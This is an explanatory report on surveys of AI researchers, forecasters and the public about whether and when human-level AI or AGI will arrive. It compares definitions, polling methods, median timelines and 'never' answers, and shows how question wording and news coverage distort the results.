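# Expert and public opinion on whether human-level AI is possible, and how the news reports it

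## What is being asked when people are asked about human-level AI?

Human-level AI is a machine that can do what people can do with their minds. It has been a goal of researchers since the field began. The 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The goal is now most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with no agreed definition. Polls on the subject go back to the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes one in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take before computers showed intelligence at adult human level.

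Over half a century, polls about human-level AI have produced answers that look comparable but often are not. Pollsters have used the same label for very different machines, and journalists have reported opinions about today's methods as opinions about whether human-level AI is possible at all.

### Possibility, method and date

People may be asked whether human-level AI is possible in principle, that is, whether a machine of any design could ever match the human mind. They may also be asked whether current methods will achieve it, or when it will arrive. Current methods mostly involve large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and scaling, which means making these models larger and training them with more data and computing power. Forecasters call an answer to the question of when a timeline, usually a year with a probability attached.

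Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible must also think that no method will produce it and that it will never arrive. But a researcher who is sure that language models will never reach human level may still expect human-level AI by 2045, from a method that nobody has invented yet.

A report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, contains opinions on both whether human-level AI is possible in principle and whether current methods will produce it. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report and 475 others answered a survey for it, according to Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*. In the chapter on AI systems with physical bodies, AAAI (2025) found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building ones that perform at human level or beyond, but conceded that nobody could yet build one. In the survey, 76 percent thought that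 "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. These two opinions are compatible, and neither includes a prediction of when human-level AI will be built.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the 76 percent as a judgment about language models alone. "Dead end" is also stronger than any answer the respondents chose, since a method can be insufficient by itself and still be part of the eventual solution. The figure may not represent all 475 researchers either, because respondents picked which chapters' questions to answer. Only 31 percent of them answered those on embodied AI.

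Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can refer to different events. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy or society. AI researchers typically forecast when the capability will exist, and economists when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 can therefore both be right. The delay can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electricity is at best a loose guide to how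 long the delay will be for AI.

### The main definitions

When Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, they avoided existing terms because they thought these would put some respondents off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They later wished they had said whether "most" meant most professions on a list or the professions that most working people have. One expert wrote that he or she could not say what a typical human was.

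The research group AI Impacts used the same term, HLMI, but defined it more strictly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest of the group's surveys, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents were instead asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Their answers put HLMI and FAOL more than sixty years apart, although the two seem to describe nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

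The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and forecasters who answer questions regularly, uses a definition of AGI that excludes physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The human standard is 2025 performance, and the system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a looser version, in which a commercial system beats top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

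Suppose any firm can rent an AI system that does better than nine in ten professionals at practically all desk work, from contracts and accounts to software, but costs three times a human wage. Robotics has lagged, so no machine can wire a house or operate on a patient.

| Definition | What machines must do | Does physical work count? | Cost | The office system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | Yes | No limit | Unclear; depends on "most" |
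| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task, better than human workers | Yes | Below that of human workers | Fails |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation, better than human workers | Yes | Below that of human workers | Fails |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than the 90th-percentile professional | No | Up to five times that of human labour | Passes |

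The office system fails the AI Impacts definitions because it cannot do wiring or surgery and because it costs too much. If its maker kept it for internal use, it would have the same abilities but would also fail the LEAP definition, because nobody could buy it.

Even specialists mix up these definitions. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues present AI Impacts' results, which came from a question about "every task", as if the question had used Müller and Bostrom's wording about most professions and a typical human. Elsewhere they say FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey's instructions ruled out that requirement.

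None of the four definitions mentions consciousness, and most AI researchers would not add it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey asked which kinds of human-level performance need subjective experience, the capacity to feel and perceive from a point of view. No item on the list got a majority among the researchers, but most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Members of the public may therefore have a different machine in mind when a pollster says "human-level".

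### What a survey can measure

With good sampling, an opinion survey measures the distribution of beliefs in a group at the time. It does not measure the future, however many people respond. Grace and colleagues nearly quadrupled their sample between 2022 and 2023, which let them estimate the average belief more precisely. They warn that the added precision came from the larger sample and not because the forecasts had converged.

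The usual summary is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean, or ordinary average, is more sensitive to extremes. Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance of existing and got a median of 2040 but a mean of 2081. Respondents could not choose a year before 2012 but could choose one as late as 5000, so a few very late answers pulled the mean up. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 153 years, a spread that the median alone doesn't show.

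Respondents could also tick "never". About 4 percent did so when asked when the chance would reach 50 percent, and 16.5 percent did when asked about 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left all of these answers out of their averages. Some surveys don't offer "never" as an option. Dreksler and colleagues, whose survey left it out, caution that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable.

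A median can hide disagreement among experts. If five of ten experts expect human-level AI in 2035 and five in 2095, the median is 2065, halfway between the two middle answers, though none of them expects it that year. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never" and 23 chose something sooner. The median answer was "more than 50 years". A reader who saw only that answer could think all the participants expected such machines eventually, but 41 percent had chosen "never".

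Grace and colleagues summarise the answers differently. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that rises from zero towards certainty over time, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI reaches a 50 percent chance in 2047. This is not the middle respondent's year, although writers often call it a median.

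The conditions attached to a question also matter. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's organisers asked experts for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent and, assuming it does happen, gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. They would reach even odds only when the conditional probability reached 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The result could easily be reported as "Experts expect AGI by 2050", which would overstate it.

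### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts polls published AI researchers, who know the methods and how they fail, and who have watched progress in their own specialities speed up or stall. Grace and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues find this mildly reassuring, because it suggests the sample is not full of people with a cause. It also means that most respondents had given the question limited thought.

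Staff at AI companies see new systems before anyone else and know their employers' spending plans, but they also have money and reputations at stake. Sarma and colleagues raise this concern about people who bet on AI timelines while holding stakes in AI companies. It also applies to staff, though they have less to gain from slanting their answers in an anonymous survey.

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, are practised at weighing evidence and turning it into probabilities. They earned those records mostly on well-defined questions with near deadlines, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Economists know how quickly firms adopt new technology and how it tends to affect wages and output, but they have no special insight into whether the next model will work.

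Philosophers can say what would count as intelligence and whether an argument that machines cannot have it holds up. Their training is at least as relevant as an engineer's to the question of whether human-level AI is possible in principle, but it helps much less with predicting when it might be built.

### The claim that it already exists

All these surveys place human-level AI in the future, and people who answered the older ones had seen only much weaker systems. The testing organisation METR rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported on 8 May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with an 80 percent success rate, up from a previous best of 1.5 hours less than three weeks earlier. Stronger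 models followed in the second half of the year, so this figure is a lower bound for December 2026.

Some academics hold that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three other scholars at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, answered yes. According to Johnson, writing for the university, they take general intelligence to mean breadth across many domains with real competence in each. They say it does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design, or performance beyond any person's.

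They then look for evidence in rising tiers, much as one would judge a person. The lowest tier is conversation at the level of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a text exchange. Next comes expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve either. They argue that language models have reached all but the top tier. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen says. They answer the objection that models state falsehoods with confidence by noting that people have false memories and biases, and they cite Stephen Hawking in response to the objection that models lack bodies.

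Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this conclusion depends on a weakened definition. They say that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on known tests do not establish this, partly because developers train models on similar material. They add that the same behaviour can have different causes. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, and nobody credits them with abstract thought. For a stricter standard they cite *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, including reasoning and memory, and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57 percent.

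The reply is strongest on reliability, which Chen and colleagues treat lightly by comparing models with fallible people. Its economic evidence is weaker, because the forecast that AI will add no more than 0.66 percent to productivity over ten years is mainly about how much firms will use the technology, and they may not use a capable system. The reply also discounts mathematical proofs of "isolated open problems" as recombinations of known techniques, but that judgement is based on the record at the start of 2026, before that year's larger advances.

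Much of the disagreement is about whom to compare the machine with. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual person, who cannot do most of the world's jobs. LEAP compares it with a leading professional in every desk occupation, and AI Impacts compares it with human workers at every task. Chen and colleagues could therefore be entirely right about intelligence even if the events described in those two surveys have not happened yet.

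## What have AI researchers said about whether and when it will come?

### Polls before 2012

In 1972, Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, and he published their answers in 1973. According to Müller and Bostrom's list of the answers, nobody expected computers to reach adult human level within 5 years. One percent chose 10 years, 17 percent chose 20, 19 percent chose 50, and 25 percent thought it would take longer. These shares add up to only 62 percent, so more than a third of the answers are missing. About three in five of the listed answers put human-level machines no later than 2022.

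Those answers were hopeful for a time when the field was facing criticism. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked it in *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI research in 1973. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

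The next poll on Müller and Bostrom's list is a 2006 vote at a Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the meeting that launched the field. The audience included every surviving participant of the original meeting, graduate students funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, and a few theoreticians. The organisers asked when machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence", wording close to that of the 1955 proposal. Fewer than one in five chose a date within 50 years, compared with at least 37 percent in Michie's poll, but the respondents and the targets were different.

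Two smaller polls followed at specialist meetings. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel gave a written survey, which was not anonymous, to 21 people at a conference on AGI. The typical respondent gave a 50 percent chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom got anonymous answers from 35 people at a 2011 conference in Oxford, and the median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Both samples were small, and people who attend such meetings already tend to take human-level AI seriously.

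### Four groups of experts, 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted a broader sample and sent their questionnaire to 549 people. They got 170 answers, a response rate of 31 percent. The respondents came from four groups:

- 43 of the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them critical of claims that progress would be easy
- 72 of the 111 people at two Oxford meetings on AGI
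- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 29 of the 100 most cited living authors in AI

The median respondent gave HLMI, in the "most human professions" sense, a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The AGI group supplied 42 percent of all the answers and had the earliest median year for a 50 percent chance, 2040, compared with 2048 for the philosophers and 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. The AGI group therefore had a large influence on the overall median of 2040, the year that writers usually repeat.

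Before asking about dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, partly to make respondents think about what the task involved. Respondents could choose several approaches. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, while artificial neural networks got 40 percent and large-scale datasets 36 percent. The latter two later drove progress, and today's language models are neural networks trained on enormous datasets. About a third of respondents (32.5 percent) chose methods "currently completely unknown". The approaches they chose made no noticeable difference to the dates they gave.

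Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist one day and estimate how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave lower estimates of 5 and 50 percent for the same periods.

### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys that ask nearly the same questions each time. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The survey drew 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, when it ran from June to August.

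The forecast for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 survey and the one in the summer of 2022. Grace and colleagues report that respondents as a group gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. The forecast for FAOL, the automation of every occupation, moved later, from 2136 to 2164. Respondents in the later surveys also expected 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay, to take longer than the 2016 respondents had predicted.

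OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. AI Impacts repeated the survey from 5 to 24 October 2023, writing to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues and paying people to take part. Grace (2025) puts the response rate at 15 percent in *FAQ*, an article answering criticisms of the method. The survey assigned questions at random, so 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

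The 2023 forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. The 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 forecast for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL. Respondents answered on the condition that science would continue without major disruption only when forecasting HLMI.

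The 13-year jump between surveys little more than a year apart looks like a real change of opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were identical to those of the previous rounds. AI Impacts had added four venues to the sample, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held views similar to those of authors from the old ones. They also ran a significance test on the half of the sample that named years for set probabilities, and found that a shift of that size was very unlikely to be chance (p = .0001).

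The shift was smaller for specific tasks. For the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years, the expected date became just one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. One reason may be that most of the tasks were already expected soon, which left little room for earlier dates. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the full list of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included wiring a new house (17 years) and researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years). Forecasts for a distant and vaguely imagined event like HLMI can change by many more years than forecasts for a near-term task like folding laundry.

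The exact years also depend on how analysts process the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that analysts must use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's three answers and in combining the curves. Even small corrections can change the headline figure. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, but it became 2060 after changes to the code and data cleaning. A difference of one year is unimportant, but 2047 is not a precise result.

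Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If someone thought their area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents implied when asked directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. These projections assume steady progress, but 60 percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17 percent said it had been faster in the first half.

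The 2023 respondents were divided on what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent gave "about even" odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10 percent two years after HLMI and 60 percent thirty years after. The two-year estimate was also 10 percent in 2016, and in response to a similar question Müller and Bostrom asked a decade before the 2023 survey.

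These results are dated, although writers still cite them as current. The survey took place in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and the article appeared in a journal two years later. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated it as the latest large expert survey. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The list of posts on the AI Impacts blog, which ends that same month, does not include them, so the 2023 answers are the newest published in the series.

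### The AAAI survey of 2025

In a survey it published in March 2025, the AAAI asked 475 respondents whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, without specifying a date. Seventy-six percent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", but this figure doesn't show how many of them doubted that any method could work.

In 2012 and 2013, a third of Müller and Bostrom's respondents already thought that unknown methods would be among the main contributors to human-level AI, yet their median forecast was still 2040. This is some reason to think that many of the AAAI's doubters were sceptical of current methods rather than of human-level AI itself.

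The answers also predate the advances of 2026. "Current AI approaches" meant those of early 2025 or before, and developers have since changed how they train and use their models as well as making them larger. Someone who voted "unlikely" could conclude from the latest systems that scaling had achieved more than expected, or that the systems' success had depended on things other than scaling. The 2025 answers therefore don't show how the same people would vote today.

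In another question, 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This is an opinion about priorities, which a researcher could hold while thinking AGI is very near, and perhaps even for that reason.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a project that surveys the same people every month instead of drawing a new sample each time. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, technologists, AI industry leaders and policy researchers, a much broader group than in the AI Impacts surveys. LEAP also surveys the general public, and a separate group of superforecasters answers the same questions.

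The Forecasting Research Institute, which organises the panel, ran the eighth wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it was that a majority of panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen. The experts' median answer was 80 percent. If it does happen, their median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

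The quartiles describe a typical expert's uncertainty, so they do not mean that a quarter of the experts expected AGI by 2039. Without the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, the median answers imply a chance of only 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065.

Oddly, these forecasts are no earlier than those of 2023. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do everything, including surgery and wiring, by 2047. LEAP's experts had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress and were considering only desk work, yet their answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The surveys differ in too many other ways to show that experts have become more cautious. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, its question requires the system to be on sale, and its analysts summarised the answers differently. More than half of the panelists must also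 agree that AGI has arrived. Some people already disagree about whether it has, and people might still be disputing it years after the event.

Asking people to predict the panel's verdict has led to a reporting error before. In the first wave, the organisers asked what share of panelists would eventually say that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario of AI progress, and at first reported the answers as if they were probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post announcing the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw no way to derive probabilities from such answers. The organisers corrected their report, which now says that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario by 2030. The AGI question of 2026 avoids that problem, because a majority either agrees or does not, and an expert can put a probability on it. But the answers are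 still forecasts of the panel's opinion, and only indirectly of the technology.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so their answers can be compared over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panelists rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where electricity, a technology of the century, is at level 8 and agriculture, a technology of the millennium, is at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters in the comparison, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Of all participants, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first forecast, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level.

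This measures AI's effect on society, not when AI will reach human level, so the rise cannot be converted into a number of years. It does suggest that nine months of news had moved opinion slightly upwards.

For nearer-term forecasts, the panel used METR's measure of the length of software tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success. The median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds for 2028. METR published its result for the Mythos preview, just over three hours, three days before the survey wave closed, when most panelists had probably already answered. This survey is the most recent in the series to ask researchers about AGI, but all the panelists answered before the stronger models of the second half of 2026 came out.

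### Reports from November 2026

More recent reports give some idea of researchers' mood but no new timeline. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers may hold this policy preference because they expect human-level AI within a few years, or because they dislike what existing systems already do, and the result does not show how many hold either view.

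Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive as soon as 2027 because, they say, AI has begun to speed up research, including research on AI itself. Sarma and colleagues had noted earlier in the year that leaders of top AI laboratories were among those who expected AGI within one to four years. They also found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. These forecasts are much earlier than the survey medians. They could be right, since the forecasters have seen newer systems than most survey respondents had. However, the opinions of a few named experts cannot show what researchers in general believe.

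### How many answer "never"?

The dates researchers predict are poor evidence of whether they think human-level AI is possible, because most pollsters ask when it will arrive and only some let people answer "never". The highest share of "never" answers came from a 2006 vote at Dartmouth, where 41 percent said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

Two other questions at the same conference help explain that number. When asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, 21 percent of 89 voters said never. Fourteen percent of 110 said never when asked the same about the brain's architecture, or how its control is organised. So many of those who ruled out full simulation seem to have had an obstacle in mind other than ignorance of the brain. The word "every" may be part of the reason, since someone who thought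 that machines could do all human work but would never have a sense of humour, say, could reasonably have voted "never".

Müller and Bostrom asked about doing jobs, and far fewer people rejected the possibility. Respondents could tick "never" for a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of HLMI, meaning that the chance would never get that high. Only 2 of the 170 respondents (1.2 percent) ticked it for 10 percent, the closest the survey came to an answer of "impossible". Seven (4.1 percent) ticked it for 50 percent. Of the 28 (16.5 percent) who ticked it for 90 percent, at least 21 had accepted that the chance would reach 50 percent, so most of this group thought HLMI was possible but that nobody would ever have good reason to be confident of it.

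In the same questionnaire, 17.8 percent of respondents, or about 30 people, chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim" from the list of research approaches. Most of them must have contradicted this later by naming a year by which HLMI would have at least an even chance of existing. Some may have misread the option or chosen it to protest against the list. Someone could quote the 17.8 percent to show that experts doubt the feasibility of human-level AI, but the 1.2 percent is the better guide because the question behind it was clearer.

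Müller and Bostrom's four groups were different people from the Dartmouth audience, and they were asked about AI doing most jobs as well as a typical worker, which is much easier than simulating all of human intelligence. The results therefore don't show that disbelief fell sharply between 2006 and 2013.

The AI Impacts surveys cannot provide a comparable percentage because Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and any such curve eventually approaches 100 percent. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 1 percent chance in 20 years and a 2 percent chance in 50 because they think it is almost certainly impossible. Their fitted curve would look like that of someone who expects HLMI in the very distant future. In the 2023 survey, the average forecast for FAOL reached even odds only in 2116, which implies that respondents thought it more likely than not that some occupation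 could still not be fully automated in 2100. The published averages do not show how much of that result came from people who thought full automation would be slow and how much came from people who thought it would never happen.

The survey data may leave out some sceptics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that several of them told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He was objecting to the questions on risk, and the ones on timing contained no such instruction, but anyone who declines the survey because of the risk questions is also missing from the timing results.

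LEAP comes closest to giving a recent figure for how likely experts think it is that AGI is impossible. If the median expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of general recognition before 2100, the remaining 20 percent covers the possibility that AGI is unattainable, but also that it arrives after 2100, that it costs too much to meet the definition, that a catastrophe or a ban intervenes, or that the panel cannot agree. The typical expert must therefore put the chance that AGI is impossible below 20 percent. Because this is a median, a minority of experts could still put the chance of AGI close to zero.

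### The surveys side by side

The table's "even odds" column gives the year by which respondents thought the chance would reach 50 percent, if the pollsters asked for a year.

| Survey | Respondents | Target | Even odds or main result | "Never", or the nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | At least 37% said within 50 years | None listed |
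| Dartmouth vote, 2006 | 123 conference participants | Every aspect of human intelligence | 19% said within 50 years | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four expert groups | Most professions (HLMI) | 2040 | 1.2% for a 10% chance; 4.1% for 50%; 16.5% for 90% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 published AI researchers | All tasks (HLMI); all occupations (FAOL) | 2061; 2136 | No figure |
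| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 published AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2060; 2164 | No figure |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2047; 2116 | No figure |
| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 respondents | AGI from scaling up current approaches | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely; no date | No figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | LEAP experts from several fields | Majority of panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 20% chance of no such agreement before 2100 |

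## How much do the answers depend on the wording?

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), when every occupation could be automated, they did not reach 50 percent until 2116. It is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate once machines could do every task better and more cheaply. This is the largest known effect of question wording on AI timelines. Grace and colleagues found similar gaps in their two earlier surveys.

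| Survey | 10% chance: HLMI | 10% chance: FAOL | Gap | 50% chance: HLMI | 50% chance: FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI and FAOL respondents differed moderately on when machines would have a 10 percent chance of being able to do everything, and far more on when that chance would reach 50 percent.

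AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people asked when HLMI would arrive should have held much the same opinions as those asked about FAOL, and something in the questions must have caused the gap between their answers. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what it was, but their data are enough to test some possible explanations.

A job may be more than a list of tasks. A manager has to combine many tasks, carry responsibility and keep working for months, so a researcher could expect machines to master each task long before they could replace the manager. But the definition of HLMI puts no limit on the size of a task, so running a hospital ward for a year also counts as one. Read literally, FAOL is the easier target, because it requires only that machines "could be built" for each occupation, while HLMI requires machines that can already do every task.

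More probably, the respondents asked about HLMI were not thinking of the hardest tasks. In the 2023 survey, they expected HLMI, which covers all tasks, in 24 years, while other respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. This could be because HLMI only requires machines to beat human workers, hardly any of whom can solve such problems, but that would not explain why Grace and colleagues' chart also places two occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, later than HLMI.

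The questions before the FAOL question may have drawn attention to these hard cases. AI Impacts first asked the FAOL respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to estimate when that would happen. Anyone who had just dated that occupation could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. AI Impacts did not ask the HLMI respondents any of this first. Since the FAOL question always came after these questions, nobody can separate their effect from that of the word "occupation". In a clean test, a third group would name the last task that machines will master, then estimate when HLMI will arrive.

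Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this explains at most part of the gap. When Adamczewski recomputed the curves by the published method, the chance by 2110 was 80 percent for HLMI and 50 percent for FAOL. If disruption explained the whole gap, the FAOL respondents must have seen about a 38 percent chance (1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.8) that war, collapse or something similar would delay the technology past 2110. For 2051, when HLMI was at just over 50 percent and FAOL at 20, the same calculation gives about 60 percent. Researchers are unlikely to have been that pessimistic about the next 28 years.

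In the preprint of their article, Grace and colleagues mention two further possibilities that came up when they tried the questions on test respondents. People may associate physical work with "occupation" but not with "task", or they may take FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines.

The answers about the last occupation count against the physical explanation. Computing and mathematics was the most common category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Most of this is desk work. Respondents also expected that in 17 years a machine would be able to wire a new house, well before the HLMI date. The adoption explanation is harder to dismiss. AI Impacts told all respondents to consider only feasibility, but even specialists have since described FAOL as if it required deployment, and the survey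 did not measure how many respondents made the same mistake.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Pollsters can ask for a timeline by naming a probability and asking for the year (fixed probabilities), or by naming a year and asking for the probability (fixed years). AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of these formats for the whole survey. It asked half of them how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI, and the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

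The answers differed with the format of the question, though the format should make no difference. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years ought to say "20 years" when asked for the number of years and "50 percent" when asked for the probability. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities question said 20 years for a 50 percent chance. The median respondent to the fixed-years question gave HLMI only a 30 percent chance within 20 years, and 50 percent within 40.

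After curve fitting, the fixed-probabilities answers reach even odds in 2040, and the fixed-years answers reach them in 2057. The well-known date of 2047 combines the two. Sarma and colleagues estimate that wording can shift a forecast by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

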